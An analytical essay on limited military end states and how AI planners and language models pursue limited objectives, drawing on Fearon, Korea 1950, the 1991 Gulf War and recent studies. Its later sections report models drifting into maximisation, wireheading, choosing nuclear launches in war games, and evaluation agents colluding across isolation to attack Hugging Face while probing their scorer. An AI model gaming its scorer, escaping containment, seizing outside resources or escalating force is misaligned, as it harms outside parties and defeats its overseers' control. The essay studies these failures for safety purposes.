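The enemy's own statements are little help in judging whether the end state has been reached. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist Fearon analyses a simple model in which one state can announce how willing it is to fight before the other makes a demand. If the announcement has no consequences of its own, it doesn't change the demand, because a state would make whichever announcement served it best, true or not. Likewise, an enemy with hidden launchers would deny having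 them as firmly as an enemy with none.

Opening the coast to inspectors would be more convincing, but it would also show them the air defences. Fearon describes a similar dilemma before Japan's war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake, because they had no reason to believe its claims about the quality of its army, and revealing its plan of attack could have ruined it. An enemy with no launchers might likewise refuse inspections to keep its air defences secret, so a refusal is weaker evidence that it has launchers than it seems.

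### How long the strait must stay open

Now suppose the launchers really are gone and the enemy has agreed to leave shipping alone. If the risk that it closes the strait again runs at a constant rate of h per year, the chance that the agreement survives for T years is

S(T) = e^(−hT).

| Required duration (illustration) | Chance of lasting at a 5% yearly rate | Yearly rate needed for a 95% chance |
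|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 95% | 5.1% |
| 5 years | 78% | 1.0% |
| 10 years | 61% | 0.5% |
| 50 years | 8% | 0.1% |
| No end date | 0% | 0% |

If an order to keep a strait open has no end date, a planner cannot guarantee success against a constant risk of closure, however small. There is always more risk to remove, even though the order looks like a limited end state.

Assuming a constant rate may be too pessimistic, since former enemies sometimes reconcile. If the rate starts at 5 percent and halves every year, the agreement has a 93 percent chance of lasting forever. If it halves every three years, the chance is 81 percent. But a planner would struggle to tell which of these futures it was in. A termination criterion of thirty days without an attack would be met 99.6 percent of the time at a yearly rate of 5 percent and 96 percent at a rate of 50 percent, so meeting it is almost no evidence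 about the years ahead. If quiet were the only evidence, it would take about 300 years of it to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate was below 1 percent.

The planner can lower the rate by keeping forces on the coast. Suppose they deter the enemy with the same diminishing returns as before, so that y packages reduce the yearly rate to 0.05 × e^(−y/10). A 95 percent chance of peace then takes 16 packages for five years, 23 for ten years and 39 for fifty years, and the packages have to stay for the whole period. A penalty applied once per package would treat 39 packages stationed on the coast for fifty years like 39 packages sent on a single raid, so designers would have to penalize each package for every year it stays.

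Each added requirement also lowers the chance of meeting them all. If the requirements are independent, a 95 percent chance of reopening the strait, a 92 percent chance that no launchers remain and a 78 percent chance of five years' peace give only a 68 percent chance of all three. To raise that to 95 percent, with each requirement equally likely to be met, the planner would need 41 packages instead of 30, two independent searches instead of one, and a yearly risk of about 0.3 percent, instead of 5 percent, that fighting resumes.

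Accepting that the agreement could fail may take fewer resources. If it has a 5 percent chance of failing each year, the planner would have to reopen the strait two or three times in fifty years on average, using 30 packages each time, and could send them home in between. This works only if the enemy is no stronger the next time.

### Why a beaten enemy cannot promise to stay beaten

The possibility that the enemy will recover creates what Fearon calls a commitment problem. Two sides may fail to reach a settlement that both would prefer to a costly war because one side will later have the power and incentive to break it, and no authority exists to enforce it. Hidden information can also prevent such a settlement.

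His model of preventive war can be applied to the strait. Suppose full use of the strait is worth 1 a year and the two sides can divide that value between them. Each side values a benefit next year at 90 percent of the same benefit this year. A war costs the planner's government 2, and the winner controls the strait from then on. Just after the bombing, the enemy would have a 5 percent chance of winning. By next year it will have rebuilt, and its chance will be 50 percent.

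Once the enemy has recovered, it can demand 70 percent of the strait's value each year, the most that the planner's government would give up to avoid a war. The government keeps 0.3 a year. Even if the enemy concedes everything in the first year, peace is worth

1 + (0.9 × 0.3)/0.1 = 3.7

to the government, whereas attacking now is worth 0.95 × 10 − 2 = 7.5. Both sides would do better under a permanent agreement that gave the enemy a fifth of the value. The government would get 8, and the enemy would get 2 instead of the 0.5 at most that it could expect from a war. But the enemy can't bind itself to ask for only a fifth after it has rebuilt, so the government attacks.

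In general, Fearon finds that the declining side prefers to attack when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, c is the declining side's cost of war, and δ is the weight on next year's benefits.

Neither side in this model lies or misjudges the other, so better inspections would not help. The declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it expects no attack. Fearon's example is Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, its control of so much oil would have given it leverage over American policy, though it would not have invaded the United States.

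One solution is for the rising side to give up some sources of its new strength. The enemy could let foreign engineers dismantle its missile factory, for example. Territory is harder to hand over, because it can be a source of strength. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more. The Soviet Union then invaded. If a planner demanded the enemy's coastal islands as security, the enemy could likewise refuse, even if it was willing to leave shipping alone.

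Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism underlies this kind of war, wars over strategic territory, and wars that begin because striking first is an advantage. It is less clear how often this mechanism alone causes wars. Fearon thinks German fears of growing Russian power made Berlin more willing to risk war in 1914, but doubts that those fears alone caused it.

An AI planner would reason this way only if its objective covered a long enough period, as with the truce that a planner with a long horizon might reject. If the planner must keep the strait open for five years, the best time to attack may be just after the enemy has complied, when enemy forces are weakest.

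### Korea in 1950

The United Nations' aim at the start of the Korean War seemed to have a clear geographic limit. On 25 June 1950 the Security Council called on North Korea to withdraw to the 38th parallel. Two days later it asked members to help South Korea repel the attack and restore peace and security in the area. Troops can finish repelling an attack, but the resolution gave no date or test for deciding when peace and security had been restored. In August, *U.S. Courses of Action in Korea* (Allison and Emmerson, 1950), a State Department draft, still described the two tasks together as the UN Command's military objective.

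American officials then had to decide what to do once their forces reached the parallel. Lay's *United States Courses of Action With Respect to Korea* (1950), a staff draft for the National Security Council, shows how the aim could grow. The staff did not want a return to the position before the invasion or a stalemate that kept UN forces in Korea indefinitely. They were prepared to negotiate, but not on terms that would invite another attack. Unifying Korea, which the UN General Assembly had supported since 1947, would remove the border that North Korea had crossed.

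The staff wanted unification only if it carried no substantial risk of general war with the Soviet Union or China. They advised getting UN approval first, because the existing resolutions clearly covered only driving the invaders back. The commander, General Douglas MacArthur, could operate north of the parallel to destroy the North Korean army, provided that no major Soviet or Chinese forces had entered, announced that they would enter or threatened to resist. He was to keep UN operations away from the Chinese and Soviet borders. The council's revised version of the paper is dated 9 September.

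Six days later, MacArthur landed forces at Inchon, far behind the North Korean lines. *Defining the Operational End State* (Matthews, 1996) argues that the landing achieved the original military end state by forcing the invaders back, and that this success made President Harry Truman more willing to accept MacArthur's advice to go north. South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, intended to unify the country in any case. According to the Army history on Korean War Online, MacArthur received authority to cross the parallel on 27 September, and the UN General Assembly tacitly confirmed it on 7 October.

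Part of the reason for going further was that peace might not last, since an intact North Korean army could have invaded again. But unification was also an old ambition that suddenly looked easy to achieve, and the planning papers don't establish which motive mattered more. An AI planner could go further for either reason. If it had to secure a lasting peace, it would have a reason to eliminate the northern army, and expecting an easier campaign could make it score a larger aim above a smaller one. The written safeguards failed to stop the advance because they depended on judging whether China would intervene, and MacArthur was convinced that it wouldn't.

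After China entered the Korean War, the aim became unclear. Vego (2025) recounts in *Determining Political Objectives* that MacArthur complained of having to send men to their deaths in a policy vacuum, and that he and the Joint Chiefs wanted to know the political objective before proposing a course of action.

The armistice of July 1953 left the border close to where it had been before the war. Lay's *U.S. Objectives and Courses of Action in Korea*, a report to the National Security Council, still listed unification as the long-range objective, but the immediate one was to keep a position of strength. A National Security Council paper from November 1953 proposed telling the Communists that a new attack would bring a response not confined to Korea. The limited settlement rested partly on this threat of a much larger war. Full-scale fighting has not resumed in 73 years, and American troops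 are still in the South. But that record alone can't rule out a risk of about 4 percent a year that it will resume.

### The Gulf War of 1991

In the war to expel Iraq from Kuwait, the United States stopped near its original aim. President George H. W. Bush's *National Security Directive 54* (1991) authorized force to get Iraqi troops out, restore Kuwait's government, protect American citizens abroad, and promote the security and stability of the Persian Gulf. The White House had adopted the same four aims as guiding principles the previous August. The directive also recognized Iraq's territorial integrity and ruled out support for changing its borders.

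The first two purposes had a clear end point, but Gulf security did not. The military tasks also went well beyond Kuwait, and included destroying Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities and eliminating the Republican Guard, its best troops, as an effective fighting force. Bush halted the attack on 28 February, after about 100 hours of ground fighting, although much of the Republican Guard had escaped.

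Another clause in the directive could have produced a much larger war. It made replacing Iraq's leadership an explicit American objective if Iraq destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells. Bush encouraged Iraqis to overthrow Saddam Hussein, but he did not send the army to Baghdad to do it. An AI planner that applied the clause as a fixed rule would have added overthrowing the government to its end state. The directive also said that only the president could decide that its purposes had been met, so Bush could stop without proof that the Gulf was secure.

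The unfinished part then had to be enforced. According to the National Security Archive, UN weapons inspections continued until 16 December 1998. American and British aircraft patrolled large parts of Iraq until 2003. After the American-led invasion that year, the Iraq Survey Group searched for banned weapons. It found that Hussein had tried to preserve his ability to rebuild them while appearing to cooperate so that the UN would lift sanctions.

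Charles Duelfer, who led the later part of the search for Iraq's weapons, told senators that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles after the 1991 war, as Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* reported. But Iraq had done much of this in secret, so inspectors could not confirm it. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq’s Illicit Weapons Gone Since Early ‘90s, CIA Says* (2004) reported that Iraq had possessed no such weapons for more than a decade before the invasion, but that Hussein had hoped to rebuild some if sanctions eased. He had no written plan for doing so and no staff in place.

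Even control of the whole country did not bring certainty. The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, quotes Duelfer's report as leaving open, after more than a year of searching, a small possibility that weapons remained. RFE/RL reported that Duelfer told senators he could not definitively answer some questions about hidden stocks, although he judged that none existed. If people with an army in the country could not be certain, a planner ordered to make certain would never finish. Even proof in 2003 that Iraq had no weapons would not have settled what Hussein might do in 2010, because a search can't rule out a future decision to acquire them.

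### Should armed forces plan toward end states at all?

Some military writers think experiences like these discredit the idea of an end state. Anthony Cordesman, a defence analyst, argues in RealClearWorld's *The “End State” Fallacy* that attempts to control the aftermath of a war have almost always failed. War changes societies in ways nobody predicts, and he counts the 1991 victory among those that brought no stable result. He recommends sustained influence, often for a decade or more, and cites the American effort during the Cold War as an example of what it can achieve.

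In *The End of End State*, Davis (2016) objects to how end states affect decisions, because military planners start from a fixed destination and try to remove ambiguity, while political leaders need to keep their options open. He wants the armed forces to change their planning process and vocabulary to suit the politicians. An AI planner would make this mismatch worse if it treated an early statement of aims as final.

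The defenders use some of the same wars to argue the opposite. Matthews uses Korea to show what happens when leaders drift from the agreed end state, and the Gulf War to show what a clear one can achieve. Bame (2001), in *The Exit Strategy Myth and the End State Reality*, agrees about the Gulf War and also counts the American intervention in Haiti in the 1990s as a success. He argues that forces in Lebanon and Somalia met their first objectives and then took on aims that were too ambitious. Vego holds that military leaders can't offer workable options until they have a clear and achievable political objective. He notes that in 1990 General Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, insisted on knowing the objectives before he would propose any options.

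Critics and defenders of end states are closer than they sound, because much of their dispute is about how much an end state should include. Monk (2017), a critic, considers the method excellent for pushing an invading army out of Kuwait. In *End State*, he objects to using it for problems such as regional stability, which have no final solution and people can only manage until things are good enough. Bame, a defender, concedes that national strategy and diplomacy rarely reach a full end state even when the military part does. The evidence favours Monk on this narrower question, since expelling Iraq's army took weeks, while containing Iraq took twelve years and ended in another war.

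An AI planner's order could allow for this uncertainty by setting a deadline and a condition that people can observe, such as thirty days of safe passage by the end of June. People would choose the searches and decide afterwards whether to leave forces on the coast. But a narrow order can leave nobody responsible for the aftermath, so somebody other than the planner would need to be assigned to work out what happens from July. Monk blames a preoccupation with the military end state for the chaos that followed the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and the air campaign in Libya in 2011.

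Including the aftermath in the planner's own objective creates a different danger, which is that the war can become endless. Sterman (2021), in *Defining Endless Wars*, argues that this happens when a country pursues aims it can't achieve and is in no danger of being defeated. He adds that withdrawing some troops doesn't change that, because the cause is the objective. A strong force whose planner must be 95 percent sure that the strait will stay open forever would meet both conditions, even with only a few aircraft left on the coast.

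## How current AI models behave when given limited tasks and war aims

The planner in the strait illustration pursues exactly the objective its designers write down, but the AI systems that headquarters already use are language models. These learn their behaviour from text and human feedback, and have no written score that a commander can edit. Commanders give them orders in words, and the models may give an order more or less weight than intended. Researchers have tested such models on simple control tasks and in simulated crises, and in July 2026 AI agents with a limited assignment attacked a real company. Few of the experiments varied the form of the objective, so most provide only indirect evidence about whether a limited end state restrains a planner.

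### Holding a quantity at a target

The most direct tests do not involve war. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) put language models in charge of simple simulated systems. Some tasks had a limited objective, which was to keep one or more quantities close to a target, as a body does with its temperature. In another, the model had to harvest a renewable resource without exhausting it. A further task had open-ended goals with diminishing returns, so the model did best by balancing them. The study covered two small models, both now dated, in ten trials of 100 steps each.

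The models usually started well and showed that they understood their goals. Later they often ignored the target and kept increasing a quantity, or concentrated on one goal and neglected the rest. Sometimes they began to oscillate, copying their own earlier actions. Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that confusion alone doesn't explain this, because the errors consistently looked like maximization.

A planner with this fault could keep ten aircraft over the strait for weeks, as ordered, and then start adding more every day. A better-written end state would not help, because the order was already limited and the planner departed from it. In a summary of *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that they wanted to know whether an old worry about systems trained by trial and error still applied to language models. They tested two small models,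 so their results can't settle the question for current ones.

Newer models seem better at keeping to a goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) had recent models run a fictional hedge fund with orders to maximize profits, and they mostly kept to that goal under pressure to drift. But when the researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued the drift. A military planner that took over a campaign from an older system could inherit its errors in the same way. The hedge fund's goal was open-ended, so the experiment doesn't show whether a limited goal is easier to keep. *Inherited Goal Drift* also warns that agents that resist drift may be harder for people to correct.

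### When the reward itself has a limit

Limiting the reward does not guarantee that a system will do the task. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) studied agents that learn by trial and error and receive a reward for reducing a drive, which works like hunger. If dₜ is the strength of the drive at step t, the reward for that step is dₜ − dₜ₊₁. Over T steps the rewards add up to

(d₀ − d₁) + (d₁ − d₂) + … + (d_T₋₁ − d_T) = d₀ − d_T.

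An agent rewarded for reducing a drive earns a total equal to its starting drive minus its final drive, so it can never earn more than the drive it started with. Researchers have proposed such bounded rewards because they reduce the incentive for extreme actions. In several different tasks, however, agents trained this way learned to reduce the drive without doing the task it stood for, which researchers call wireheading.

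Suppose the designers in the strait illustration reward the planner for reducing reported attacks on ships from ten a week to none, with one point for each attack fewer. The planner can earn at most ten points, however much force it uses, so it has no reason to aim for more. But it would earn the same ten points by stopping the ships from reporting attacks, and the limit doesn't remove that incentive.

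A model's attitude to risk also affects how it carries out an order. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* offered models a choice between a 50 percent chance of 20 tokens and a guaranteed 5 to 15 tokens. OpenAI's full-size GPT-4.1 was indifferent between the two when the guaranteed amount was about 7.6 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.3 and GPT-5.6 at 9.5, which the researchers treat as risk-neutral. Newer models mostly calculated the expected amount and often gave little weight to what the payoff was or whether legal constraints applied. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Opus 5.5 often refused to choose.

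These gambles had no end state, so the benchmark did not compare different forms of objective. But a model that values twice as much of something twice as highly has the same linear value curve that favoured conquering the whole coast. The researchers warn that a model's choices between lotteries may not predict how it acts as an agent.

### Launching when victory is already certain

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) describes a crisis experiment that kept the goal the same while varying the need for force. Nine models advised a fictional country, Alpha, in the last of ten rounds against a rival, Beta. The models read that Alpha's leaders expected them to win. Each model chose a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 was a nuclear launch that destroyed Beta and won the game at once. Beta had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate.

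Touchent varied how much of a disputed resource each side held and kept the form of the objective the same. The objective was limited, since Alpha could not do better than win. Alpha had 10 percent and Beta 55 in the first position, both had 30 in the second, and Alpha had 55 and Beta 10 in the third. In the third position, Alpha would win without a launch. Each model faced each position 30 times in each of four languages.

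| Share of English runs with a nuclear launch | Alpha losing | Sides level | Alpha already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% | 88% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 100% | 100% |
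| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 83% | 100% |

Eight of the nine models launched at least sometimes when Alpha was already winning, and four did so every time. In one answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 justified launching on the grounds that it had no additional downside and "eliminates all residual risk". A maximizer with a limited end state and no penalty for using force applies the same reasoning when it sends all 100 packages to reopen the strait. Touchent wrote the rules so that launching was always the best move, and the prompt did not mention civilians. The result therefore shows what many models do when an order omits the downsides of force, but not how they would weigh those downsides if the order included them.

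Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to what a limited end state is meant to achieve, because it launched only when Alpha could not win otherwise. In that position, though, it launched in nine runs out of ten.

The language Sonnet reasoned in also made a large difference. With a Japanese prompt instead of an English one, its launch rate fell from 40 percent to zero when Alpha was winning, and from 93 percent to 17 percent when the sides were level. Touchent then kept the English prompt for the winning position and told Sonnet which language to write its analysis in. Sonnet launched in 93 percent of runs when told to use English and in 37 percent when told to use Japanese. Without any instruction to write an analysis, the rate had been 40 percent, so more deliberation in English did not make Sonnet more restrained.

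When reasoning in Japanese, Sonnet often raised a moral objection that the prompt hadn't mentioned. Even in English, it launched in only 1 of the 13 runs in which it used moral vocabulary, compared with 11 of the 17 in which it did not. The model seems to have added a reason to limit force that the order lacked. Touchent cautions that this doesn't show that the moral words caused the restraint, since the model produced its reasoning and its decision together. A commander also couldn't rely on a model to add such a reason, because the effect changed with the language and the wording, and five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language.

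### Deadlines in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne ranked these on a scale from −95 to 1,000, with the first tactical nuclear strike at 450, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. A side won outright if it gained enough territory.

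Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if nobody had won by then, the side with more territory won.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average escalation without a deadline | Average escalation with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
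| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one game, a contest for mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then launched a tactical strike and won. Two of its games ended in all-out nuclear war because the simulation's random accidents escalated its choices. It had chosen the action one level below that in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

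This behaviour fits the incentive that a pass-or-fail standard creates, because the game treated a narrow defeat on the last turn the same as a disastrous one.

However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the deadline or the form of the objective. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, which also differed in other ways. In one deadline scenario, the models read that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in another that "all options must be considered". This wording can't fully explain the results, because GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in both of its games over the mineral deposits, where the scenario did not mention them. But that scenario also ruled out any partial victory. The average escalation of the other two models hardly changed under deadlines, so the evidence for a deadline effect comes mainly from one model's 14 appearances.

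The result still matters for orders that use a deadline to keep a planner from searching for hidden launchers forever. In Payne's games, a side that was behind when time ran out lost. An order could instead return the decision to the commander at the deadline without counting that as a failure. The planner would then have less to gain from a last-minute attack.

The rules of the game also favoured escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to how much more forceful its action was. No model chose any of the eight conciliatory actions, which ranged from a symbolic concession to surrender. Payne finds this alarming, but one side's gain was always the other's loss, so no settlement could have satisfied both. Using more force rarely made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after only four of 28 turns on which a model used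 nuclear weapons.

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 set itself limited aims, such as restoring deterrence while "keeping nuclear risks contained". Its opponents learned that they could safely escalate, and an enemy that knows a planner's limits might do the same. Payne suspects that training on human feedback gave the model a high threshold for escalation instead of an absolute prohibition, though he can't confirm this from outside OpenAI.

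### What changes to the instructions can do

Concern that language models might escalate conflicts grew after a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, who simulated crises in which a single model played eight countries for 14 days. All five models they tested tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use. Those models are now several generations old.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of that experiment to see whether simple changes could reduce escalation. They used one small model, Mistral-7B, and ran ten simulations for each change. Every action had a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

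| Change | Average escalation score per country | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Adding a short summary of research on escalation | less than 1 point lower | 8% |
| Asking the model to plan how to balance its objectives against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Asking the model to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |
| Reducing the randomness of its answers to almost nothing | 3.33 | 48% |

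Telling the model about the dangers of escalation did little to reduce it, while asking the model to consider de-escalation before acting helped much more. That request works somewhat like a penalty on force, written in words, since it makes restraint a factor in the model's decision. Reducing randomness probably helped because a model that always gives its most likely answer rarely picks an extreme one. Even with the best prompt, escalation had risen by the last day.

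Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature. Their evidence is thin for such a broad claim, although they argue that using a small model with little safety training made the test harder. They did not measure whether the countries achieved their objectives, so the calmer models may have given up more. They kept the objectives that the original study had assigned to each country and did not compare limited objectives with open-ended ones.

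In a much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) examined how stable such advice is. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. They varied the country the model advised and the framing of the crisis, but not the form of the objective. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model recommended nuclear use in more than 2 percent of answers.

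The models' answers depended heavily on which country they advised. The average rate of nuclear threats and nuclear use was 31 percent when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for three of the eight models, by at most 8.3 percentage points.

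GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 were tested in both this benchmark and Touchent's experiment. They recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of their answers in the benchmark, but launched in 53 to 100 percent of Touchent's English runs, depending on the model and position. Touchent's models were instructed to win and faced no threat of retaliation, while Jensen and colleagues asked for a recommendation in a crisis between real countries. The two designs differ in too many ways to tell how much of the gap comes from the objective, but the task clearly matters at least as much as the choice of model.

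### The break-in at Hugging Face

In these experiments, the models' actions had no effect outside a simulation. In July 2026, however, AI agents with a limited assignment reached real computers. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation, a test in which agents work on set problems and a program called a scorer marks the results. In its August technical report, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible for the attack of 11 to 13 July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

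METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation the same month. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the scorer worked, not stealing the answers.

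Convergent incentives seem to explain some of this behaviour. Information about how others will judge success is useful for almost any task, as are access to more computers and help from other agents. The assignment's limited end point did not restrict how the agents could reach it. They took what they could use from a company outside the test, much as the strait planner would take the neighbour's airfield if its score did not account for the neighbour.

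METR's finding about the agents' motive also suggests that the task was badly specified. The agents focused on how success was measured, like the agents that learned to relieve a drive without doing the task it was meant to prompt. When it is unclear what the scorer will accept, an agent has reason to keep investigating even after finishing the work. The strait planner similarly had reason to keep searching when it could not confirm that the launchers were gone.

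These explanations are compatible, because a flawed scoring system can give an agent a goal that outside resources help it reach. But they suggest different remedies. If the scoring was the main problem, designers could publish the marking rules and penalize agents for leaving the test. If almost any difficult task gives capable agents some reason to seek outside resources, designers also need barriers that work regardless of the agents' objective.

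The incident can't show which remedy matters more, or whether the limited task made the agents less dangerous than an open-ended one would have, because there was no comparison group with clearer scoring or with an open-ended task. About 500 of the agents did not join the attack, so the incentive was too weak, or not obvious enough, to move all of them.

In the strait example, if headquarters decides whether the strait counts as open, a military planner could gain by finding out how headquarters decides, and might break into its own side's networks to do so. A clear and limited end state would not remove that incentive as long as the planner was unsure how people would apply it.

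### From simulated advice to real authority

Jensen and colleagues stress that their multiple-choice format does not reproduce how people use, or should use, language models. A staff can ask a model for alternatives, question its assumptions and reject its advice. When the researchers repeated some escalation scenarios with "None of the above" as an extra option, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Across the benchmark, the alternatives that models proposed mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them. A fixed menu can therefore make a model look more or less forceful than it would be in a real discussion.

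A fixed menu of actions also hides most of the behaviour that convergent incentives would produce. Neither Payne's 30 actions nor Touchent's scale allowed a model to acquire an extra air base, protect its own computers or make an attack harder to recall. These studies measure how violent a model's choices are, which is only one way a planner might go too far.

Instability matters more when a planner has the authority to act. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43 percent of the time, and in 24 percent of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and not in others. A staff that asked five times would notice this disagreement, which a planner acting on its first answer would miss. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of answers. If it had the authority to act and faced 100 independent crises like those in the benchmark, the chance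 of at least one nuclear strike would be about 85 percent. This calculation is only an illustration, since real crises are not independent and a real system would have other safeguards. But it shows that a rate of extreme advice that a careful staff could handle might be far too high for a system that acts alone.

The artificial setting could also make models seem more dangerous than they are. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when he asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. Such refusals might prevent the same model from planning a real attack. But they would also make it useless as a strike planner, so armed forces that wanted one would have a reason to train the model not to refuse, or to phrase the task in a way that avoids refusals. Tests on the public version of a model would then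 reveal little about how the military version behaves.

Researchers could fairly easily test how the form of the objective affects a model's behavior. They could give the model the same position, forces and deadline each time and change only the order, telling it either to reopen the strait or to destroy as many launchers as possible. They could then add a penalty for using force, let the model ask for more aircraft, and count what it requests and uses. Payne's simulation could be a starting point because its code is public, but its rules would need an outcome that both sides could accept.
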